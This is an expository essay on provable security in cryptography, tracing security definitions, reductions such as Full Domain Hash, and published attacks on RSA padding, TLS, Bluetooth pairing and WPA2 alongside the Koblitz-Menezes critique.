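With n = 77, Y can be 6. If r is 10, a 0 encrypts to 23 and a 1 encrypts to 6 × 23 = 138, or 61 modulo 77. The receiver knows that 7 is a factor of 77 and checks whether the ciphertext is a square modulo 7, where the squares are 1, 2 and 4. 23 decrypts to 0 because its remainder is 2, and 61 decrypts to 1 because its remainder is 5. A different r would have given different ciphertexts for the same bits. Goldwasser and Micali proved that an adversary who wins the game noticeably more than half the time can distinguish squares from non-squares of this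 kind without knowing the factors, which mathematicians believe is infeasible.

The scheme is very wasteful. With a 1,024-bit modulus, each bit of the message becomes 1,024 bits of ciphertext. It also has a weakness that the game does not cover. Multiplying a ciphertext by a square gives another ciphertext for the same bit. An adversary who intercepts 23 can multiply it by 4 to get 92, which is 15 modulo 77. If the adversary can then persuade the receiver to decrypt 15, it learns the original bit.

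In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon published a stricter definition that covers this attack. The adversary plays the same game but can also request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it has to identify. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. The first schemes that provably resisted it were far too slow to use.

### Defining forgery

The word "secure" had been just as vague for signatures. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest complained that cryptographers called signature schemes secure without specifying the kind of attack, and that it was therefore not surprising when an unforeseen attack broke them. They listed what an adversary might have, from the public key alone up to signatures on messages it chooses one at a time, after seeing the earlier signatures. They also listed what it might achieve, from finding the private key down to forging a signature on a single,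 possibly meaningless message.

Their definition allows the adversary the strongest kind of attack and counts even the weakest kind of success as a break. A scheme is unforgeable under adaptive chosen-message attack if no adversary with realistic computing power can request signatures on messages of its choice and then produce a valid signature on any other message, except with negligible probability. They thought this attack was realistic, since a notary has to sign more or less whatever people bring in.

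Plain RSA signatures are easy to forge. An RSA public key consists of a modulus N and an exponent e, and a signature on the number M is a number x such that x^e leaves remainder M modulo N. With N = 55 and e = 3, an adversary can choose the signature 2 first and compute 2³ = 8, which makes 2 a valid signature on 8. It can also multiply signatures together. The signature on 8 is 2 and the signature on 27 is 3, so 2 × 3 = 6 is a valid signature on 51, the remainder of 8 × 27 = 216 modulo 55.

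The definition has to apply to every use of the scheme, and in some uses a random-looking number, such as a cryptographic key, is a valid message. Nobody is likely to want a signature on 51, and Goldwasser and her colleagues conceded that such a forgery might be only a minor nuisance. But if an adversary can't forge anything at all, users don't need to consider which forgeries would hurt them.

### Bellare and Rogaway's practical programme

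By the early 1990s theorists had schemes that met these definitions, but hardly anyone used them. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, gives several reasons. Most of the schemes were slow. Theorists also avoided building on block ciphers such as DES, which were the most popular tool in practice. And the theorems were asymptotic: they described security as keys grow without limit, so an engineer could not use them to choose between a 1,024-bit key and a 2,048-bit key.

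Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway set out to prove things about the schemes that people actually used, or about equally fast replacements, and to state the results with exact numbers. One early result concerned CBC-MAC, a method that banks used to detect tampering. The sender and receiver share a key, and the sender uses it with a block cipher to compute a short tag for each message. Suppose the adversary sees tags for q messages of n blocks each, and the cipher has an l-bit block. The theorem puts the adversary's chance of forging a tag at no more than

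δ + (3q²n² + 1) / 2^l,

where δ measures how well the adversary can distinguish the cipher from a random function. With DES, l is 64. After a million four-block messages, the second term is about three in a million, but after half a billion messages it is about 65%, and the theorem promises very little. Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot found an attack that works after about 2^32 messages, or four billion. The proof and the attack together therefore leave little doubt about when to change the key.

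Bellare described a reduction as a simple "wrapper" around the adversary's program. He thought "provable security" a somewhat misleading name, because the most important step is often the definition, where nothing is proved, and because the theorem only transfers security from the hard problem to the scheme. He sometimes called the approach "reductionist security" instead. In their 2026 course *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan present a reduction as a win for science either way, because it leads to a secure scheme or a solution to a famous problem.

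### The random oracle model

Fast public-key schemes nearly always use a hash function, which made it hard to prove anything about them. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, noted that people expected functions like MD5 to have many useful properties at once, and that no formal definition captured most of them. They suggested replacing the hash function in the proof with an ideal one.

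This ideal function is called a random oracle. When it receives a new input, it generates a random output, records it and returns it. If it receives the same input again, it returns the recorded output. Anyone can use it, including the adversary, but the only way to learn anything about the output for an input is to submit that input.

A designer defines security in a world that contains a random oracle, designs a scheme, proves that it meets the definition there, and then replaces the oracle with a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway stated that the last step is heuristic. A real hash function has a short published description, so it cannot be random. They warned that one could deliberately construct schemes that are secure with the oracle but insecure with the real function, and other cryptographers later did so. They also advised against using MD5 unmodified, because an adversary who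 knows only a message's length and MD5 hash can compute the hash of certain longer messages that begin with that message, which would be impossible with a random oracle.

A proof that treats the hash function as random still has some value. Bellare argues that attacks on schemes combining a hash function with number theory usually treat the hash as random too. The proof shows that every such attack fails unless the number-theoretic problem is easy, so the adversary has to exploit some peculiarity of the hash function. This is a weaker guarantee than an ordinary reduction provides, but Bellare and Rogaway were comparing it with the usual practice of proposing a design, finding an attack, patching the design and repeating, which in their view "has not worked well".

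### A complete reduction for Full Domain Hash

Full Domain Hash is a signature scheme from Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 paper, and its proof is short enough to give in full. The signer hashes the message M to a number H(M) between 0 and N, then uses the private key to find the signature x for which

x^e = H(M) mod N.

The name "full-domain hash" refers to the hash function, whose outputs cover the whole range of numbers that RSA can work on. The standard RSA signatures of the time instead put a 128-bit MD5 hash after a long string of fixed bytes, so only 2^128 of the roughly 2^1,024 possible numbers could occur. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, knew of no attack on those signatures, but they couldn't prove anything about their security from the usual assumption about RSA.

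The security proof for Full Domain Hash assumes that inverting RSA is hard. Given N, e and a random number y, it should be infeasible to find the x for which x^e = y mod N. The proof starts with a hypothetical forger, a program that breaks the scheme under adaptive chosen-message attack, and builds an inverter that uses the forger to find x. The inverter does not have the private key, but it controls everything the forger receives, because the forger has to get both hash values and signatures from it.

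Let q be the total number of messages whose hashes come up during the run. The inverter works as follows:

1. It gives the forger N and e as the public key, and secretly picks a random number j between 1 and q.
2. When the forger asks for the hash of the i-th message, the inverter usually picks a random number r, returns r^e mod N as the hash, and keeps a note of r. For the j-th message, it returns y instead.
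3. When the forger asks for a signature on one of these messages, the inverter returns the r from its notes. If the request is for the j-th message, the inverter has no signature to give and the run fails.
4. When the forger produces a forged signature, the inverter checks whether it is for the j-th message. If so, the forgery is a number x for which x^e = y mod N, so the inverter has solved its problem.

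In step 2, the inverter avoids needing the private key by choosing the signature r first and then calculating a hash to match it. A real signer starts with the hash and needs the private key to find the signature. With N = 55 and e = 3, the inverter might pick r = 2 and give 8 as the hash of the message. If the forger later requests the signature, the inverter returns 2, and the forger can confirm that 2³ = 8.

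The forger can't detect the deception. Each number modulo N has exactly one e-th root, so if r is random, r^e is random too, as a random oracle's output should be. The planted value y is also random. The forger therefore behaves exactly as it would against a real signer and can't deliberately avoid the j-th message.

The forger might request a signature on a message without first asking for its hash, or produce a forgery on a message whose hash it never requested. In either case, the inverter makes the hash query itself. So if the forger makes q_hash hash queries and q_sig signature requests, q is at most q_hash + q_sig + 1.

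The reduction also shows how a proof can avoid the paradox that had worried Williams and Rivest. The inverter can answer signature requests only because it chooses the hash values. A real adversary must use a fixed hash function, so it can't do this, and collecting genuine signatures doesn't help it invert RSA.

### How much security the theorem guarantees

The inverter succeeds only if it correctly guesses which message the forger will attack. If the forger succeeds with probability ε, the inverter succeeds with probability at least ε/q. In Bellare and Rogaway's example, the forger makes 2^60 hash queries and 2^30 signature requests. Even if nobody can invert RSA with probability above 2^−61, the theorem only limits the probability of forgery to about 1/2.

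The same loss can be expressed in computing time. Suppose a forger always succeeds and takes T steps. The inverter succeeds in about one run out of q, so it needs about q runs, or q × T steps in total. If inverting RSA takes at least 2^128 steps, then q × T must be at least 2^128. With 2^60 hash queries, q is very close to 2^60, so

T ≥ 2^128 / 2^60 = 2^68.

The factor of 2^60 is the tightness gap, which is how many times more work it takes to solve the hard problem through the reduction than to run the attack that the reduction uses. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if the gap is close to 1 and loose if it is large. A million machines that each do a trillion steps a second could do 2^68 steps in only about five minutes.

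The theorem does not rule out a faster way to forge signatures, but nobody has found an attack on Full Domain Hash that exploits the gap. The fastest known method is still to factor N.

A user who wants the theorem itself to guarantee 128 bits of security has to choose a larger modulus N, which makes RSA harder to invert. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that a 3,447-bit modulus with Full Domain Hash gives the same guarantee as a 1,024-bit modulus with a tight reduction. RSA signing time grows roughly as the cube of the modulus length, so signing would take nearly 40 times as long.

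They avoided this loss by changing the scheme. In their Probabilistic Signature Scheme (PSS), the signer adds a fresh random seed to the message before hashing. When the forger requests a signature, the inverter picks the seed and assigns that combination of message and seed a hash whose signature it knows. It can do this because the forger almost certainly hasn't queried that combination before. The inverter can therefore embed its problem in every hash query the forger makes on its own, without guessing which one matters. With a long enough seed, the reduction is essentially tight.

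In *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (2000), Coron found that much of the loss could be avoided without changing the scheme. The original inverter plants y in the answer to a single hash query, while Coron's plants disguised copies of y in many answers, returning y × r^e mod N with a new random r each time. For example, if N = 55, e = 3, y = 9 and r = 2, it returns 9 × 2³ = 72, which is 17 mod 55. A forger who attacks that message produces the signature 8, because 8³ = 512 is also 17 mod 55. Dividing 8 by r gives 4, which is the inverse of y that the inverter needs, because 4³ = 64 is 9 mod 55.

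Planting more copies makes it more likely that the forgery will be useful, but it also makes it more likely that the forger will request a signature the inverter cannot provide. Let p be the probability that the inverter leaves a query unplanted. It must be able to answer all q_sig signature requests, and the forgery must then be on a planted message, so it succeeds with probability of at least

p^(q_sig) × (1 − p)

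for a forger that always succeeds. This is largest when the inverter plants about one query in every q_sig + 1, and the maximum is about 1/(2.7 × q_sig). The number of hash queries has disappeared from the formula.

With 2^30 signature requests, the guarantee rises from 2^68 steps to about 2^98, or 2^96.6 with the factor of 2.7 included. The same million machines would need several thousand years. This helps because the signer can limit q_sig by refusing to sign more than a billion messages with one key, whereas the adversary can compute as many hashes as its resources allow.

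Coron's paper improved the security guarantee for Full Domain Hash by a factor of about half a billion, although the scheme was exactly as hard to forge as before. A reduction gives a lower limit on the work an attack requires, and that limit depends on the ingenuity of the proof as well as the strength of the scheme. Coron later published a proof that no reduction of this kind could do better, but ten years afterwards Kakvi and Kiltz found a subtle flaw in it, which they described in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*. His result holds only if the RSA function is "certified", meaning that anyone can verify from the public key that no two inputs give the same output.

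### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA encryption

Companies were slow to adopt schemes with security proofs until an attack on a widely used scheme without a proof gave them a reason. When a 1990s web browser connected to a secure site, it chose a secret, padded it to the length of the site's RSA modulus and encrypted the result. The padding followed PKCS #1, a standard from RSA Data Security. The padded message was a 0 byte, a 2 byte, a string of random nonzero bytes, another 0 byte, and then the secret. The random bytes prevented an adversary from identifying the secret by encrypting guesses, but the format had no security proof. Bellare and Rogaway had warned in their 1993 paper that the paddings used in practice usually did not guarantee that the message was hard to find.

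In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher, a cryptographer at Bell Labs, showed how to recover an RSA-encrypted message from a server's error messages. Many servers decrypted whatever they received and reported an error if the padding was wrong. An adversary who had recorded a ciphertext c could choose a number s and send the server c × s^e mod N. Because RSA preserves multiplication, this decrypts to m × s mod N, where m is the original padded message. If the server reported no error, the adversary knew that m × s mod N began with the bytes 0 and 2, and so lay within a known narrow range.

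The first success takes tens of thousands of attempts because few numbers begin with those two bytes. Each success rules out many or most of the remaining possibilities for m, which helps the adversary choose better values of s. With a 1,024-bit key, about a million messages to the server were usually enough to find m. The adversary could then read the recorded session without learning the private key.

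Bleichenbacher's attack was a weak chosen-ciphertext attack, because the server revealed only whether the padding was valid. Rackoff and Simon's definition lets the adversary see complete decryptions, so any scheme that meets it also resists Bleichenbacher's attack. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway had designed a padding called OAEP to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. It was about as fast as the old padding and came with a proof in the random oracle model, although the proof was later found to contain an error. Bellare points out that Bleichenbacher's attack did not work on OAEP, even though he and Rogaway had not thought of that attack when they designed it. DES, by contrast, resisted differential cryptanalysis because its designers already knew about it.

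RSA Laboratories adopted OAEP in version 2.0 of PKCS #1 the same year, and Bellare reports that the proof was part of the reason. MasterCard and Visa also specified OAEP for encrypting card numbers in their online payment protocol, SET. By 1999, Bellare wrote, standards bodies had started to consider whether a proposed scheme had a proof.

The encryption padding had no security proof and turned out to be vulnerable, but the lack of a proof did not reliably predict failure. The signature padding in the same standard had no proof either, yet nobody has found a general way to forge those signatures when the software checks the padding correctly.

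The old encryption padding also stayed in use for a long time because web protocols kept it for compatibility. The protocols required servers to hide whether a message's padding was valid, but many servers failed to do so. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that several major websites were still vulnerable to a version of Bleichenbacher's attack, and they used it to sign a message with Facebook's private key.

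## Protocols with proofs that were attacked in use, 2001 to 2019

A security proof can contain a mistake, which leaves its theorem unsupported and possibly false. It can also be correct but describe a system that differs from the one people run. Between 2001 and 2019, attackers exploited such differences in TLS (which protects web connections), Bluetooth and Wi-Fi.

### Krawczyk's proof for TLS

TLS and its predecessor SSL begin with a handshake, in which the browser and the server agree on secret keys. The sender then uses these keys to encrypt each message and to compute a short tag from it, called a message authentication code (MAC), which lets the receiver detect tampering.

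Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, noted that three popular protocols combined encryption and authentication differently. SSL computed an authentication tag from the message, then encrypted both together. IPSec encrypted the message, then computed the tag from the ciphertext. SSH encrypted the message, computed the tag from the unencrypted message, and sent the tag alongside the ciphertext. Krawczyk showed that only IPSec's order is safe with every secure cipher and every secure message authentication code.

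His counterexample for SSL's order uses a one-time pad. Before encrypting, the sender replaces every 0 in the message with 00 and every 1 with either 01 or 10. An eavesdropper learns nothing, but an adversary can flip the first two bits of the ciphertext and watch how the receiver responds. If the first message bit is 1, the flipped pair decrypts to 10 or 01, which still encodes 1, so the tag matches and the receiver accepts. If the first message bit is 0, the pair decrypts to 11, which is invalid, and the receiver reports an error. The adversary therefore learns the first bit, and can recover a password bit by bit in the same way.

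Krawczyk also had good news for SSL. Its implementations mostly used either a stream cipher or a block cipher in CBC mode, and he proved that its order was secure with both. In CBC mode, the sender XORs each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

y_i = E(y_(i−1) ⊕ x_i).

The first block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies an extra block called the initialisation vector (IV). Krawczyk concluded in his abstract that "the current practical implementations" using these modes were safe.

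Krawczyk's theorem for CBC assumed that every message filled a whole number of blocks, that the tag was exactly one block long, and that each message had a fresh random IV. TLS 1.0, the version then current, padded messages to fill the last block and used the last ciphertext block of one message as the IV for the next. Krawczyk warned that slight changes to the encryption could be fatal, and the attack that followed closely resembled his own counterexample. He had also remarked that designers often encode messages for padding and that applications often reveal errors.

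### The padding attack of 2003

The last byte of a padded TLS message gives the number of padding bytes before it, and each of those bytes must have that same value. A 61-byte message, a 20-byte tag and the length byte take up 82 bytes. Filling the last 8-byte block takes six padding bytes, so the padded message ends in seven bytes that all equal 6.

In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that an adversary can decrypt messages by using a receiver who reveals whether the padding is valid. Suppose the adversary has recorded a ciphertext block y and the block before it, y′. The plaintext of y is D(y) ⊕ y′, where D is decryption with the unknown key. The adversary sends the receiver a block r of its own followed by y, and the receiver computes D(y) ⊕ r. If the last byte of the result is 0, the receiver sees a valid message with no padding.

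The adversary tries different last bytes for r until the receiver accepts the padding. If the receiver accepts 112, the last byte of D(y) is almost certainly 112. If the last byte of y′ is 19, the last byte of the plaintext is then 112 ⊕ 19 = 99, the code for the letter c. The adversary next sets the last byte of r so that it decrypts to 1, and varies the byte before it until that also decrypts to 1. By repeating this for each remaining byte, the adversary can read an 8-byte block in at most about 2,000 attempts, although the block has 2^64 possible values.

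In 2003 *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*, by Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, got around two features that had seemed to make TLS immune. TLS encrypted its error messages, and it ended the session after any error, so the next attempt would face a new key. But the server stopped immediately if the padding was wrong, and took longer if it was right because it went on to compute the MAC. The researchers sent the longest messages TLS allowed to increase the difference. The server's response time averaged 21.57 milliseconds for bad padding and 23.63 for good padding.

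They coped with the changing keys by attacking a password that Outlook Express sent at the start of every session. The program logged in separately for each mail folder and carried on despite the errors. They used a dictionary to try the most likely letters first, and needed about 166 sessions for a 50% chance of finding an eight-character password. That took half an hour if the program had five folders and checked for mail every minute.

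Krawczyk's theorem was still true, but his model did not include padding, so it could not represent padding errors. Koblitz and Menezes quote three later researchers who called his proof mathematically correct but his model inaccurate. IPSec's order, which he had recommended in general, would have prevented the attack, because a receiver who checks a tag on the ciphertext rejects the forged message before looking at the padding.

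### TLS 1.1 and the proof of 2011

*The TLS Protocol* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006) specified version 1.1, which kept the old order but tried to hide the difference in timing. When the padding was wrong, the server was to compute the MAC anyway before rejecting the message. Bad padding leaves the server unable to tell where the message ends (*Attack of the week*, 2013), so Dierks and Rescorla suggested assuming that there was no padding. They acknowledged that this left a small timing signal, because the MAC would take slightly longer on some messages, but wrote that it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

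Version 1.1 also gave each message its own IV. This closed another gap between TLS 1.0 and Krawczyk's model, but much of the web was still using 1.0 in 2011, when Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated the BEAST attack. The adversary in this attack can make a browser send data of its choice and knows that the next IV will be v. To test a guess g for an earlier plaintext block, whose ciphertext y followed the ciphertext block y′, the adversary has the browser send g ⊕ y′ ⊕ v. The browser XORs this with v, leaving g ⊕ y′, and encrypts it. The result equals y only if the guess is right.

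In the standard definition of a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary submits a whole message before seeing any of its ciphertext. Antoine Joux and two colleagues had already shown that CBC mode becomes insecure if the adversary can choose each block after seeing the encryption of the previous one. They were thinking of smart cards that encrypt data as it arrives.

In the same year, *Tag Size Does Matter*, by Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, analysed TLS with its padding included. It described an attack on messages that combined short tags with variable amounts of padding. An extension to TLS 1.2 allowed this combination, but software did not yet use it. The paper also proved that the encryption in TLS 1.1 was secure under certain assumptions, even against an adversary trying to learn the length of a message.

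One of those assumptions was uniform error reporting, meaning an adversary whose message fails can't tell why. Paterson and his colleagues stated that their proofs did not necessarily apply without it. Whether a real server met this condition depended on whether an adversary could exploit the timing signal that Dierks and Rescorla had judged too small to matter.

### Lucky Thirteen

Kenneth Paterson, who co-wrote the 2011 proof, and Nadhem AlFardan showed in *Lucky Thirteen* (2013) that the signal was large enough. The most common MAC in TLS at the time used SHA-1, a hash function that processes data in 64-byte pieces and needs nine bytes for its own padding, so the MAC takes four hashing steps for an input of up to 55 bytes and five for an input of 56 to 119 bytes. TLS puts a 13-byte header in front of the message before computing the MAC.

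Suppose the adversary sends a ciphertext that decrypts to 64 bytes. If the padding is invalid, the server treats the text as unpadded and removes only the 20-byte tag. The remaining 44-byte message and the header total 57 bytes, which take five steps to process. If the decrypted text ends in two bytes that both equal 1, the server removes them as well. The input is then 55 bytes and takes four steps, so the error message arrives slightly sooner.

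The difference is around a microsecond, less than a thousandth of the one in the 2003 attack. Recovering a block took about eight million sessions from the same local network, or fewer if the adversary already knew something about the plaintext. The attack was much easier against DTLS, a version of TLS for applications such as video calls, because DTLS doesn't end the session after an error. Royal Holloway, the researchers' university, called the attack on DTLS fully practical, and noted that people had believed the earlier countermeasures made CBC mode in TLS secure.

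AlFardan and Paterson wrote that their attack did not contradict the 2011 theorem but limited its relevance to practice. Developers rewrote their software so that decryption would take the same time whatever the padding, but this was hard to do completely. TrustedFirmware later had to repair its TLS library against a variant in which a program on the same machine monitors the processor's cache to time the MAC computation.

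### Side channels

A side channel leaks information through the physical behaviour of a device, such as its timing, power consumption or radio emissions. A security definition lists everything the adversary can see, and the usual definitions include messages, ciphertexts and tags but not timing.

Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and Anton Mityagin proved that letting an adversary submit tags for a message authentication code (MAC) and learn whether they are correct does not help it forge one. But if a program compares a 16-byte tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer to reject a tag whose first byte is right. The adversary can then find each byte separately, with at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses (each repeated enough times to get a reliable measurement) instead of about 2^128.

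OAEP, the RSA padding that had resisted Bleichenbacher's attack, had a similar problem. In 2001 James Manger showed that an attacker could decrypt OAEP ciphertexts if the server's timing or error messages revealed the stage at which decryption had failed. The definition OAEP was meant to satisfy assumes that every invalid ciphertext gets the same answer.

Some theorists responded by adding leakage to their models. Their theorems typically guarantee security if only up to some amount of secret information leaks, such as half the bits of the key. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can promise such a limit for a real device, since leakage depends on its construction and on how close the adversary gets. They add that a defence against one side channel can open another. For example, a device may perform dummy operations so that processing a 0 in the key takes as long as processing a 1. An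 adversary who can disturb the device at a chosen moment can then find the 0s, because disturbing a dummy operation doesn't change the result.

They conclude that formal models of side channels are hopeless and that designers have to rely on ad hoc countermeasures. That seems right for power and radio emissions, but too pessimistic for timing. Programmers can write code in which neither the order of operations nor the memory addresses depend on secrets, and tools can check this. The guarantee still assumes that the processor's basic operations take the same time for all inputs.

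### Bluetooth pairing

Two Bluetooth devices pairing for the first time agree on a key using the elliptic-curve version of the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, here with arithmetic modulo a large prime. A rule for adding two points gives a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself repeatedly. The starting point P is public. One device picks a secret number s and sends sP, and the other picks t and sends tP. Both can compute stP, and they use its x-coordinate as the key. An eavesdropper sees sP and tP but has no feasible way to find s or t.

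An adversary who can alter messages might still agree on a separate key with each device and relay the traffic between them. In Bluetooth's numeric comparison mode, each device therefore displays a six-digit number computed from the two public points and some random values, and the user confirms that the numbers match. The designers aimed to give an adversary no more than one chance in a million of succeeding.

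Lindell's *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (2009) gave a proof that this mode was secure in Bluetooth 2.1, under suitable assumptions about the cryptographic functions and without a random oracle. His version of the protocol computed the six digits that users compare from both coordinates of the public-key points, but the Bluetooth standard used only the x-coordinates.

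Nine years later, Biham and Neumann, in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, attacked the unprotected coordinate. The adversary intercepts the two public points, changes both y-coordinates to 0 and passes them on. The x-coordinates haven't changed, so the displays match and the user approves the pairing.

The altered points are not on the right curve, but the devices do not detect this. The formulas for adding points use a but not b, so they also work for points on any curve with the same a. For example, (3, 5) is on the curve y² = x³ − 3x + 7. Changing the 5 to 0 gives (3, 0), which is on y² = x³ − 3x − 18, and a device can multiply that point in the same way.

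Adding a point with y = 0 to itself gives the "point at infinity", the curve's equivalent of zero. Any even multiple of such a point is therefore zero, and any odd multiple is the point itself. If a device's secret number is even, it computes zero as the shared point, which the popular implementations all represented as (0, 0). With probability 1/4, both secret numbers are even, and the devices accept a key of 0. The adversary can then decrypt everything they send.

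Otherwise the pairing fails, which probably looks like an ordinary glitch. If the user tries again, the adversary's overall chance of success rises to about 44%. Biham and Neumann also described a more active version that succeeds half the time. In it, the adversary learns from the first device's next message whether that device's key is zero. If it isn't, the adversary guesses the other device's key and re-encrypts all the traffic between the two devices.

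Checking that a received point satisfies the curve's equation would have prevented the attack. The standard listed this check as one of several optional defences against a known attack that uses invalid points. Most manufacturers had chosen another option, changing the secret number regularly, which does nothing against Biham and Neumann's method. The two researchers found that chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel were vulnerable, as was Android's Bluetooth software. The manufacturers issued patches, and the Bluetooth standards group changed the specification.

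Lindell's claim about the Bluetooth standard was false. The theorem he proved may well be true, but it is about a protocol that uses whole points, in which the six digits would almost certainly have differed. A reviewer could have checked every step of his proof without finding the problem, because finding it required comparing his protocol with the standard. Finding an error inside a proof requires checking the steps themselves. Such an error in the proof for OCB2, a standardised encryption method, kept a serious attack from being noticed until 2018.

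Lindell did not think Bluetooth users were safe in practice, and warned in Dark Reading's *CSI* that version 2.1 was very easy to implement incorrectly. In *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, Fischlin and Sanina found another mismatch, which is that Lindell's model assumes a new secret number for every pairing while the standard lets devices reuse one.

Fischlin and Sanina also point out that most proofs cover one pairing mode at a time. In one attack that combines two modes, the adversary pairs with one device by numeric comparison and with the other by passkey entry. The user types the six-digit number displayed on the first device into the second, and both devices end up connected to the adversary. Since no proof could show that Bluetooth as a whole authenticates devices, Fischlin and Sanina proved a weaker result. If two devices allow only the strongest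 type of pairing, an adversary who does not actively interfere when they first pair cannot break into their later connections.

### Key reinstallation in WPA2

WPA2 was the successor to WEP, a Wi-Fi security protocol that had been broken. In 2005, a group that included Changhua He and John Mitchell published a proof that WPA2's handshake keeps the session key secret and authenticates the device and the access point to each other. In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2 that contradicted neither result.

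The handshake has four messages. After the third, the device installs the session key, sets its packet counter to the starting value and sends the fourth. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter. An adversary can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

WPA2 encrypts each packet by XORing it with a stream of bytes that depends on the key and the counter. Resetting the counter makes the device reuse the same stream, which is as dangerous as reusing a one-time pad. The adversary can then decrypt packets without learning the key. The flaw was worse on some Android and Linux devices, which installed an all-zero key because their software had erased the real key from memory after its first use.

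The 2005 proof did not specify when, or how often, a device should install the key. Cryptographers had separately proved that WPA2's encryption was secure if the counter never repeated for a given key, but nobody had proved that the handshake guaranteed this condition. Manufacturers could fix the flaw with a software update that stopped devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

### TLS 1.3

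Koblitz and Menezes describe the history of CBC in TLS as a repeated cycle of proving a model secure, seeing attackers exploit a detail it omitted, and changing both the protocol and the model. Defenders of provable security can reply that the models improved each time. The 2011 proof included the padding that Krawczyk had left out, and after *Lucky Thirteen*, cryptographers developed definitions in which the adversary learns why decryption failed.

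They can also point to TLS 1.3, which the Internet's standards body published in August 2018 after four years of work. Researchers analysed the drafts while the designers could still change them. In late 2015 Cas Cremers and three colleagues examined a draft with an automated tool and found that a proposed way for clients to identify themselves late in a session would let an adversary impersonate them. The designers changed the proposal before anyone depended on it. TLS 1.3 also dropped CBC mode and RSA encryption and uses only ciphers that encrypt and authenticate in a single operation.

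The analysis of TLS 1.3 still had gaps. In *Partially Specified Channels*, Patton and Shrimpton (2018) studied how the protocol protects data after the handshake, letting the adversary make every choice that the standard leaves open. They found that security depended crucially on some of those choices.

In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on the TLS 1.3 handshake, which they called Selfie. Two machines can use TLS 1.3 with a secret key they already share instead of certificates. Each machine treats knowledge of the key as proof that it is connected to the other. But if a machine acts as both client and server with the same key, an adversary can send the machine's own messages back to it, and it will complete a handshake with itself. A server that queries its partner about whether a backup exists could then receive its own answer. Earlier proofs missed the attack because they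 had not covered a machine that used one shared key in both roles.

The attack did not affect ordinary web browsing, because browsers act only as clients. Users of shared keys can prevent it by giving each machine a fixed role or by including the machines' identities when deriving the keys, as the standards body recommended in 2022.

No practical attack on the ordinary, certificate-based form of TLS 1.3 seems to have appeared between 2018 and 2025. Early analysis probably helped, as did removing features that had caused trouble for twenty years. The problems found were mostly in software or in older versions running alongside TLS 1.3. In 2020, for example, developers discovered that GnuTLS, a widely used TLS library, had been protecting its session tickets with an all-zero key until the first scheduled key change. Anyone who could intercept a connection could use this to impersonate a server,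 even under TLS 1.3.

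## Koblitz and Menezes's critique and the replies, 2004 to 2026

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes regard attacks like those on TLS and Bluetooth as symptoms of cryptographers' wider tendency to expect too much of security proofs and promise too much to everyone else. Koblitz is a number theorist who helped invent elliptic-curve cryptography, and Menezes helped design MQV, a widely standardised method for agreeing on keys. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) examined several typical security proofs and argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics "is of limited relevance here". They developed the paper into a series and reviewed them all in a 2019 retrospective, last updated in 2021.

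The critique angered many theorists. When the Journal of Cryptology printed the first paper, its editor, Maurer (2007), called it a "position paper" in *Editor's Note* and reported that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. The quarrel grew after Koblitz (2007) took the criticism to readers of the Notices of the American Mathematical Society in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*. Oded Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Hugo Krawczyk and Avi Wigderson each replied in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*. In *The Koblitz Controversy*, Katz (2007) conceded that the earlier papers contained "some valid points" but rejected their conclusions and disliked their tone. Much of the exchange was about motives and manners, but the participants also disagreed about what a proof is worth.

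### Five places where a proof can fail

Koblitz and Menezes list five things that can each fail even when the others are sound: the description of the system, the definition of the adversary, the assumptions, the proof itself, and the interpretation given to practitioners.

The description did not hold for Bluetooth, because Lindell had proved a theorem about a slightly different protocol. In another case, the designers of a fast way to check many signatures at once left out the security proof and wrote "Details omitted due to page limits." Colin Boyd and Chris Pavlovski broke the method, which did not check that part of each signature belonged to the right set of numbers.

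A definition can fail when people use a scheme for a purpose nobody foresaw when the definition was written. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest's definition of unforgeable signatures, for example, isn't enough for an online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers. Bob can steal Alice's prize if he can create a public key of his own under which her signature on the winning number is also valid.

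One provably unforgeable scheme makes this easy. The public key is a modulus n and a number t, and s is a valid signature on a message with hash h if s^h leaves remainder t modulo n. Suppose Alice's key is n = 253 and t = 241, and her ticket hashes to 3. Her signature is 10, because 10³ = 1,000 leaves remainder 241. Bob picks the modulus 517, works out that 1,000 leaves remainder 483, and registers 517 and 483 as his public key. Alice's signature now passes as his. Bob hasn't forged a signature, so the theorem that the scheme is unforgeable still holds. In 2015 Andrew Ayer found that a similar trick would have let an adversary get a certificate for any site under a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates. The designers fixed the protocol before anyone used it.

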